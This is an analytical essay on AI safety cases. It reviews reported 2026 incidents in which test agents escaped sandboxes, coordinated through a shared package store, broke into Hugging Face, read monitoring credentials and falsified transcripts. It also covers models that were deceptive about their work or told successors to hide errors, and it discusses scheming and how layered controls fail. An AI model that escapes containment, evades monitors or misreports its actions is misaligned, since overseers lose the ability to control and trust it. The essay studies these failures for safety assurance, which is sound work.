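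Barrett and colleagues take their definition of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Roughly, to understand a subject is to be committed to a connected body of information about it that is grounded in fact, answers to evidence, and supports nontrivial conclusions. They apply this definition to four things a decision-maker needs to understand: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way.

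They propose two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, sets out why the available understanding is good enough. It has to show that the argument is coherent and based on evidence, and that it either agrees with outside sources or explains why it doesn't. It also lists what Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, which are simplifications that are untrue but true enough for the purpose. The rule of three's assumption that test trials are independent is often one of these.

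In the second document, a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide. To support the claim, they show that they can reason about, explain, predict, challenge and revise each of the four things. They must also list what they do not grasp and say whether it matters. For the hypothetical model M, an examiner might ask an executive what would happen to the safety case if someone published a better hacking tool in the ninth month. An executive who had read only the summary might answer that M failed two hundred times, so it is still safe.

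Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. The first was a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write their software, with the danger that the agent might scheme. The analysis led the team to withdraw an assurance about oversight that the safety case had inherited. They also found three timing problems with the claim that RobotCorp could take the agent down. The response might lag behind detection, the agent might become more capable while the case was in force, and some of its code would already be in customers' robots.

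The second scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barrett and colleagues chose it because the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher. They found that the method still applied, but that the argument has to rest on theory where nobody can measure the system directly. They suggest that an inability to understand a very advanced AI may be useful to know about, and this inability would be a reason not to sign a Personal Understanding Statement.

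The researchers call the method "generative" because looking for weak points in their understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the argument. But they ran the trials on their own method and have not yet given the tests to any decision-maker. The trials are fair evidence that the method prompts good questions, but they provide no evidence that it can distinguish an executive who understands from one who has only rehearsed the answers.

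### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In 2026 OpenAI moved some of its safety argument into training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. On 29 September it published guidelines for such runs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the guidelines call for a structured safety argument before frontier reinforcement learning begins. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist should all review it, and any one of them should be able to stop the run.

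Much of this resembles what Feakins and colleagues asked for. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures that reduce a hazard at its source, such as removing rewards for cheating from training tasks, penalising models that exploit the test environment, and hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders. The guidelines also include written dissents describing how a run might fail, an account of residual risk, and an investigation of the root cause when a model misbehaves. Senior managers would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Training would then have a named authority able to stop it, which the Oxford and SaferAI researchers could not find in the published plans for deployment.

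However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The York analysis of CBRN help begins with pre-training data, so the first place to reduce that hazard is outside the guidelines' scope. The evidence that a model is aligned also still comes largely from evaluations. OpenAI sensibly wants developers to track how often models recognise evaluations and to set thresholds that block a run, but the count can miss cases where a model recognises an evaluation without revealing it.

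OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the "emergent complexity" at each new level of ability makes it hard for them to be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. This is close to the reply about missing design knowledge, and it is a fair reason to expect weaker arguments about what a model will do. It does not justify vagueness about who owns a risk or who can stop a run, and the guidelines are specific on both points. Safety cases that fall short are a harder problem. A regime that presumes a system unsafe would not let the operator proceed with one, but where a full case is only an aspiration, a run can go ahead even if its reviewers, who all work for the company, consider the argument incomplete.

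thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff. He thinks the full list would put the company miles ahead of current practice but would still not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The post also covers OpenAI's decision, in the same week, to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. Those tests did what a final check should do. A York-style case would also have to explain which part of the training made the model worse, particularly as OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

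By November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and holds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it is released to the public. This answers the York complaint about timing, but only partly answers the one about reasons. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain. The argument at that stage is therefore mainly a control argument, whereas an aircraft engineer gives reasons, based on the design, to expect the aircraft to work properly.

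A control argument during training can still be sound, and the developer can test much of it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

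## What failed in the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI took these precautions after its agents, during a security test in July 2026, reached the internet from a supposedly closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during tests. If the measurement position is right, a feasible test would usually have exposed the false assumption behind such an incident beforehand, whereas the conceptual position implies that at least some failures should involve an assumption that more tests of the same kind would also have relied on.

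### The Hugging Face incident

The security test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to see its models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests in its products. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, each run had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. Agents could still install the software they needed from an internal package store shared by many runs.

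OpenAI was therefore relying on the environment to contain models whose usual safeguards were off. It assumed that the isolation would hold, that the runs were independent of one another, and that an agent given an impossible task would simply fail.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents and about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in the shared store. Between 8 and 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

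Impossible tasks seem to have started the incident. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. METR found that within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the agents could have handed in the answers they had. If METR is right, keeping answer keys off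 the internet would not have prevented the attack.

No one has found evidence that the agent intended to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Analysts who had listed only the hazards of a hostile model might well have missed this hazard.

### Independence without a broken part

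METR explains that agents could post to the message board with the minimal permissions needed to install software, because the store was not designed to keep its users apart. An engineer who checked every setting against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was assuming that agents would use a shared service only for its intended purpose.

A test is a worse measurement when its runs are not independent. The correction described earlier for prompts written from one template also applies to runs that share information. If the results of 1,200 runs on one board had a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as ten independent runs. Nobody has published the real correlation, but a developer who reported 1,200 trials would be claiming far more evidence than it had.

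Coordination among agents also creates a hazard that no single agent poses and that falls outside a system boundary drawn around one run. According to METR, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to inform the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of their work in turn.

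### The warnings OpenAI had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the package store in May, and an internal team noticed both the notes and unauthorised internet access late that month.

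On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the wider network. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the store, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store, closed the routes they knew about, and let the security tests resume on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in the rebuilt store.

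The June alarm resembles the 2004 duct rupture on another Nimrod, in that people had direct evidence that the system was unsafe and did not treat it as such. OpenAI says the significance of the message board was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. A rule to stop the test after any unexplained communication between runs would have helped. A better test or a better theory of agents would have made little difference at that point, because the monitor had already raised the alarm.

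### Could a feasible test have revealed it?

Testing could almost certainly have revealed the flaws in the isolation. In October, OpenAI set teams of its strongest models to try to break out of copies of its research systems. It had already cut most of the connections to the outside, keeping only some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in almost every one of these services, the teams found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access.

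Those teams had advantages that testers in June would have lacked. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) says the teams included an early version of GPT-6 Astra Cyber, had the infrastructure's source code, and used hundreds of billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). But the agents in July found a way out without being asked to look for one. OpenAI could have told the same models to look for one before the real test, and they would probably have found it.

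Independence could also have been tested. In October, OpenAI put agents in separate virtual machines and asked them to exchange invented secrets, and the agents found several ways to do it. In most of these tests, OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a protocol, so the results are weaker evidence about channels that nobody has thought of. The agents in July needed no such hint to use the message board, and a simple version of this test would very likely have exposed that channel.

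The training records already contained evidence about the models' behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of runs and found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during training, and that training had rewarded them when this worked. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website gave it no way to set one, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

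OpenAI acknowledges that its reviews became better at finding such behaviour once it knew what to look for, so the task looks easier in hindsight than it was. It also says that finding a hidden shortcut is often what a good agent should do, which makes it hard to say which shortcuts to penalise. Reading more transcripts would not solve that part of the problem, because it is a question of definition.

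The same caution applies to OpenAI's replay of the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company ran the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how often it would catch a different one. An alert also doesn't guarantee that staff will intervene, since those on call in June had an alarm and did not stop the run.

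The collective is the strongest evidence for the view that safety assurance is limited by its core assumptions. ExploitGym scored each agent separately, on the assumption that the runs were separate. Running it a hundred times as often would not have cast doubt on that assumption, and would have given more agents the chance to meet. Once somebody doubted it, though, a simple test of another kind could have settled the matter. OpenAI's list of hazards had no entry for contact between runs, and the notes from May could have supplied one.

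OpenAI calls the incident a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but the first two do not seem rare. The trouble in May and the company's next disclosed breakout also began with tasks that agents could not complete with the tools they had.

### The September breakout

That breakout tested the changes OpenAI had made over the summer. By August the company had withdrawn the research model behind most of the attack, tightened its network security, and extended monitoring to more of its research. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

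On 20 September, a model in training had to identify the author of a blog post. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the search tool returned nothing useful, so the model looked for another way and found a misconfigured network service that passed its queries to the outside. It used the service to question a public chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it shortly afterwards. The system should then have stopped the run automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

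The isolation failed again, and so did the automatic stop. But the monitor and the people behind it were effective, and the model reached only a chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and abandoned training the model involved.

In November, OpenAI introduced a central stop system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every request for model output in OpenAI's research now needs Control Room's permission, so a decision to stop a job takes effect within 35 seconds, whatever the job's code does. If Control Room fails, it blocks all output. Each research job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had described as an aspiration in September.

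### Configuration errors and mistaken beliefs

Anthropic relied on its testing environments in much the same way. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also disclosed an incident in which a model reached a real organisation during an evaluation.

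Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* links to a report under the headline claim that Claude "escaped" testing, a word that fits the July agents at OpenAI better. A model instructed to attack a target can reach a real company without getting past any barrier if testers have left its environment open by mistake. The false statement in that case is "this environment has no connection to the internet". An engineer can check it in minutes by trying to connect, without needing a view about how models behave.

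Anthropic later revised its account after finding a fourth break-in in transcripts that its first search had missed. Reuters reported the addition in September, about six weeks after the first disclosure. Leaving out a batch of files was another plain error, and a list of every test environment would probably have prevented it. Until the correction, anyone who cited "three cases in 141,000 transcripts" was citing a count from an incomplete search.

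Mistaken beliefs about behaviour are harder to check because there may be no faulty setting to find. OpenAI has described another case in which a model working on a long task ran into a security scanner and took a series of steps to get round it. The approval system judged steps one at a time, and each looked acceptable on its own. The model even openly described what it was doing. OpenAI paused the model's internal use, built new evaluations from such incidents, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

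Most of the incidents mix the two kinds of mistake. The service that let queries out in September was misconfigured, but an open connection does no harm until something uses it. Engineers have always left a few such gaps, and they could often rely on ordinary software not to look for them. An agent with a blocked task may try every gap it can find. Configuration checks that were good enough for ordinary software are therefore too weak for these models. How much stronger the checks need to be depends on how persistently a model searches for gaps, which developers can measure.

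### Tests that found something

Testing also had successes in 2026. In the clearest case, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because its pre-release tests found a fault. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

This is good evidence that such tests can catch faults common enough to show up in them. It doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the same tests have missed. The tests did not stop GPT-6 Astra, which tended to do worse work on safety research. People noticed this later by working with it.

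The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that others will install.

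The figures were measured with the classifiers off, which is also how the July agents ran in OpenAI's own research environment. They are therefore more relevant to that environment and do not show what a customer would see.

The result is awkward for OpenAI's safety argument because it reverses the order of the two models in OpenAI's own simulation, where Sol often tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure and Astra never did. Both results can be correct, because the situations differed and the institute's figure counts completed attacks, which depend on ability as well as inclination. If both models began an attack in 40 per cent of the institute's runs, and Astra finished about three in four of its attacks and Sol about one in six, the results would be close to the published ones even though the models were equally inclined to attack.

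Counting attempts separately from completions would show which explanation is right, so better measurement can remove this doubt. In the meantime, a developer who cited only the test Astra passed would give a misleading picture of how it behaves. The institute's work strongly supports having someone other than the developer choose some of the tests.

### When layers multiply

On 18 November OpenAI published an account of how it protects its models from training to release. It describes four layers: aligning the model, confining it in sandboxes, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring what it does. IT之家 reports that OpenAI concluded from what happened in July that it cannot rely on sandbox isolation alone to restrain highly capable models. Once staff begin to use a model, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment,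 system-level protections and live monitoring.

Layers are attractive because their failure rates seem to multiply. Suppose each of three layers fails to stop one escape attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one attempt in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that in 5 per cent of attempts an agent gains control of a machine on which all three layers depend, and so defeats them all at once. Each layer can still fail one time in ten overall, with the remaining failures independent. All three then fail together in slightly more than 5 per cent of attempts, about fifty times as often as if all their failures were independent. Engineers who tested each layer separately would get the same three failure rates in either case. A fourth layer on the same machine would barely help, but one on a separate machine that also failed one time in ten would cut the joint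 failure rate to about 0.5 per cent.

The July incident had such shared weaknesses. The package store supplied the agents' software, carried their messages and gave them a way out. On 19 July, agents that had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure read 956 stored secrets, which OpenAI says included credentials for its security monitoring tool. The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of those it checked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. If one had, a single success would have weakened both the isolation and the monitoring.

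OpenAI's report accordingly recommends overlapping, independent controls, on the grounds that a group of agents would then have to get past all of them simultaneously. But agents can also get past them one at a time over several days and tell one another what worked. Even if each agent had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, there would be an even chance that at least one of 700 agents did, and the others could then copy its method.

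Multiplying the miss rates of what OpenAI calls layers does not always give the overall miss rate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by reviewing models, investigating agents and finally a person. If each stage examines only what the previous one flagged, later stages can reduce false alarms but cannot catch what an earlier stage missed. If the probes miss 10 per cent of dangerous behaviour, the whole chain misses at least 10 per cent. OpenAI also audits its internal traffic, which could catch some of those cases.

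Developers can test for shared weaknesses by measuring how often each layer fails when the earlier ones have already failed. The chance that three layers all fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails when the first has failed, times the chance that the third fails when both have. Tom's Hardware describes October tests of this kind, in which OpenAI assumed that an agent had already left its sandbox, evaded the monitors and taken full control of its host machine. The testers then checked whether it could still reach the internet. Such tests come much closer to measuring the combined risk that a safety case must estimate than testing each layer separately does. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all of OpenAI's fixes.

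Independence is hardest to establish for the alignment layer. A model's character affects how hard it tries to defeat the other layers, so an alignment failure may raise the failure rate of every other layer. Tests of independence would have to use a model that is really trying to escape. OpenAI told its red-team agents to try, but a model with its own reasons to escape might behave differently.

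### What a few disclosures can support

One incident is enough to refute a general claim, so after July no developer can claim without further argument that agents in separate sandboxes are independent. But a handful of incidents cannot show how often such assumptions fail, because companies do not publish how many comparable runs went well and may not publish all the ones that went badly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, the public has detailed accounts of only a small share of the incidents.

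The selection also favours the measurement position. People can disclose only the incidents they notice, so every case on the record left traces that a person or a monitor could find. A fault that no test could reveal would not appear there. Feasible tests could have exposed most of the false assumptions of 2026, but this is therefore weaker support for the measurement position than it looks. It does not support the conceptual position either, because the record would look the same whether such faults went undiscovered or did not exist.

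Published accounts also change. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists corrections to the early reports, including OpenAI's later statements that Astra was not involved and that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. Dubach does not consider these changes a failure of public reporting, as long as each correction is dated and explained.

Outside investigators depend on the company for access. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they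 describe as often unreliable.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In its six days at OpenAI, it did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's planned remedies.

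## Could a convincing case be made for a far more capable model?

OpenAI tested its new safeguards in October against the strongest models it had. To rely on those results for next year's model, it will have to assume they still hold for a model that may be better at finding gaps, hiding its plans and recognising tests.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained in 2022 why such an assumption might fail. He wished AI safety could work like car safety, where engineers crash a test car, fix what broke and crash another. He saw four obstacles to this and nicknamed each one.

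In the Lance Armstrong problem, a model learns to look safe instead of being safe, just as Armstrong looked clean for years while doping. If a change in training makes deception rarer in tests, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when it would be caught. The King Lear problem is that good behaviour may last only as long as the supervision does. Lear gave his kingdom to two daughters who flattered him while he was choosing and turned on him once they had power. The lab mice problem is that researchers can only study existing models, which may lack the abilities that would make a later model dangerous. Models far beyond human ability might also coordinate, manipulate people or reason in ways that nobody can prepare for, which Karnofsky compares to first contact with aliens.

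The shortage of suitable models has eased since then, as he expected. Researchers can now study real models that cheat, falsify their transcripts or cooperate with copies of themselves. They have also begun to measure how often models recognise tests, which bears on the Armstrong problem. The King Lear problem is harder to study. Testers can try to persuade a model that it has escaped its developer's control, but they can't let it escape, because a bad result would be the disaster they are trying to prevent. They need a simulation that fools the model, and the more capable the model is, the harder it is to show that it was fooled.

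### Can developers keep learning from failures?

Some researchers think developers can manage without a guarantee about future models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as saying that developers can revise their safeguards incrementally as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, says alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He thinks they can recover from failures because no new model will bring a decisive advantage over everyone else. He expects no such advantage because a new model needs a lot of capital, it improves fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth.

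This argument works only if the tests and monitors that caught the last model's faults also catch most of the next one's. Findings about one model do not have to hold for the next. If an honest model has a dishonest successor, the developer can find out, correct the fault and carry on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a system able to overpower humanity has to be safe the first time it gets the chance. He accepts that engineers learn from failures they survive, but after this failure nobody would be left in a position to correct the system. He doesn't count practice with weaker systems as an earlier attempt, because a weak system that behaves well never had the option of overpowering humanity.

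The dispute turns on several questions of fact:

- Will each model be only a little more capable than the one before?
- Will a fault show up in a mild form before it shows up in a dangerous one?
- Will developers have time to understand one failure before they build the next model?
- Could people recover from the first serious failure of a model that is able to overpower them?

Learning from failure is a safe strategy only if the answer to all four questions is yes. The incidents of 2026 give partial support. The monitoring that OpenAI extended after July caught September's breakout quickly, without needing a theory of superintelligence, but the isolation had failed again. The unusually large gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview counts against the idea that capabilities increase in small steps. The incidents provide no evidence on the last question, because people could still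 shut down every model involved.

A long record of failures that people survived is weak evidence on that question. Suppose each new generation of models has a 30 per cent chance of a serious failure, and 1 per cent of serious failures are irreversible. Over ten generations, the chance of an irreversible failure is about 3 per cent. Now suppose that the irreversible share rises to 30 per cent for the last three generations because those models can resist correction. The total chance rises to about 26 per cent, but the first seven generations would look the same in both cases.

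A developer can check some of this as it goes. Before each release, it can predict the new model's behaviour from tests of the old one and from replayed conversations, then record how often its predictions are right. Ten correct predictions in a row would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. A record of frontier releases grows slowly, and it would be poor evidence about a jump in capability larger than any it contains.

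The optimists also qualify their argument. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer that techniques for using AI to supervise AI have worked better than he expected, but that a lot will start to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Few people in this debate claim that present methods will work at every level of ability. People disagree about how capable models can become before the methods stop working, and whether anyone would notice in time.

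### Westover's objection

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies called for "pacing" AI development, or deliberately limiting its speed. A popular proposal is to make a company halt whenever outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover (2026) rejects this proposal in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, partly because he thinks nobody currently knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

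Westover's other objections would apply even if safety cases were perfect. He imagines a magic box that can always correctly determine whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. He would still oppose a rule that blocked only the releases the box identified as harmful. Spies could steal a model, or the methods for building it, from a company that never released anything dangerous. A company that waits for the box to identify a harmful release may also be unable to stop in time. And rivals have less reason to believe a company that promises to stop later than one that stops now. These arguments are about security and timing, so they are not evidence about whether a sound safety case is possible.

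His worry about incentives is partly separate too. Companies will press auditors to approve their models, and he fears that dangerous work will continue with that approval. Auditors in any industry face such pressure. But if nobody knows what a good case looks like, auditors have to rely on their own judgement, and an outsider cannot easily tell an honest mistake from a favour to the company.

The strength of the theoretical objection depends on what "dangerous" means. GPT-6 Astra is dangerous by OpenAI's own rating, but a developer can still argue that access limits, classifiers and monitoring keep its risks acceptable, and can test each of these safeguards. Joshua Clymer, who opened the subject in 2024 by describing four types of safety argument, thinks companies could already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse. Skilled testers have spent thousands of hours trying to bypass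 Anthropic's safeguards, and a company can watch the black market for methods that work.

The objection is much stronger for a model that could defeat any restriction its developer knows how to build. An inability argument is then false and a control argument fails, so the developer has to argue either that the model is trustworthy or that the developer can rely on the judgement of other AI systems. Clymer has sketched an argument of the second kind. Developers start with a system that they trust on a limited range of tasks, because it behaved well on similar tasks and they have reason to think that it wasn't faking. They ask it to build a second system that is safe on harder tasks. The second helps to build a third, and so on up to superintelligence. Clymer thinks that with a couple of years of careful research, developers might be more than 95 per cent confident in the result.

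So there is at least a theory of how such a case could be made, and Westover's "even in theory" is too strong unless he means that no such theory is compelling. But Clymer's chain of handovers begins with a system that is not gaming its tests, and nobody can yet establish that with much confidence. The risk of failure also grows with each handover. If each of ten handovers has a 98 per cent chance of preserving safety, the chance that all ten do so is about 82 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, each would need a chance of about 99.5 per cent.

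Clymer does not expect companies to be able to give high assurance against extinction-level threats within five years, so he and Westover largely agree about what companies can show now. They disagree more about whether it is worth trying to write the argument down.

### Is it worth writing the case anyway?

Greenblatt made the most detailed argument that companies won't produce a convincing safety case in time. In early 2025, he estimated that if companies built, within four years, AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, they would have less than a 20 per cent chance of producing a high-assurance safety case. He counted a case as high-assurance if it showed that a company's activities carry a total existential risk of perhaps less than 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime.

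Security is one obstacle, because a thief who copied the model could run it without any of the safeguards in the case. The company would therefore need to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to reach that level of security within four years.

The other main obstacle is scheming. His estimate of its probability, like Pan's for Mythos Preview, depends heavily on the prior. He could imagine lowering it to about 3 per cent if all the evidence turned out very favourably, which he considered unlikely. To meet his limit of 0.25 per cent, the developer would then have to argue that other measures cut the risk about twelvefold. Monitoring and restrictions might do so, but he thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold cut would be infeasible without unacceptable drawbacks. He thought a fourfold cut was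 more achievable, but it would leave a risk of 0.75 per cent, three times his limit.

Developers could use AI to speed up safety research. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimated this would add the equivalent of six years of work before the decisive model arrived. But five of those years would come from systems so capable that they would need a strong safety case of their own, at least to show they were not sabotaging the research.

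These are one researcher's estimates, and a reader who starts with a lower probability of scheming will find the limit easier to meet. Greenblatt thinks a case for a looser limit of 5 per cent risk would be more feasible, but would probably still require the same level of security. He also expects most companies to carry on without a case, because pausing for several years would end their chances of competing.

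He also complains that writing a safety case puts people in the frame of mind of arguing that a model is safe. He would rather they analysed the risk and looked for evidence of danger that other people would find convincing. Haddon-Cave wanted the Nimrod's successors to have a "risk case" for much the same reason.

Clymer had the opposite experience. He expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, and says that working on them improved his own. While trying to write one, he noticed that a model might turn against people too rarely for tests to reveal it, and then pass on to all the other copies the argument that had persuaded it. He concluded that developers might need a mixture of models that do not share the same faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread their methods in a comparable way, through a message board. Other defenders add that a written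 case gives basic researchers, engineers and officials a shared document to work on.

The two differ less than they seem to, because Clymer also prefers risk reports as a near-term policy and thinks publishing full safety cases is more work than it is worth. Researchers could settle part of the disagreement by giving two groups of engineers the same AI system with planted weaknesses, asking one group for a safety case and the other for a risk report, and counting the weaknesses each group found.

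### Apollo's four claims

The assessments that OpenAI arranged with outside evaluators in November 2026 offer a more modest way to proceed. Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do damage inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor. Apollo's argument is close to the York complaint about judging only the finished product. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposed that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or falsify its safety claims.

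Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures used to align or control it or its successors. Apollo will assess four claims that together form a small safety case, and each claim depends on an assumption.

| Claim | Main evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, rewards and records of changes to the training | Assessors would recognise a harmful incentive, and a bad goal would not arise without one |
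| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Evaluations and red-teaming | The testers try hard enough, and the model does not behave better because it recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour | The records cover the relevant use, and the monitors notice attempts |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Models' written reasoning and trials of the monitors | A model that planned subversion would reveal the plan in a form that monitors can read |

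Apollo and OpenAI encountered two of these assumptions when they trained models against scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results, and that the results depend on researchers being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

The training records depend less on readable reasoning than the other evidence does, because they show which actions earned a reward even when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. They can also contain warning signs. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

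None of the four claims is about a future model. To apply them to one, OpenAI would also have to claim that the new model is similar in the relevant ways. The claim about training would carry over best if OpenAI reused the same data and rewards, because assessors could compare the records directly. Even then, a more capable model might earn rewards in ways its predecessor never discovered. The claim about internal use would carry over worst, because a stronger model can do things its predecessor could not have attempted.

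### What the assessors are allowed to see

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements give them much less. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible or to protect security or intellectual property, but not because it would look bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

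Apollo will publish two reports under rules that thezvi quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

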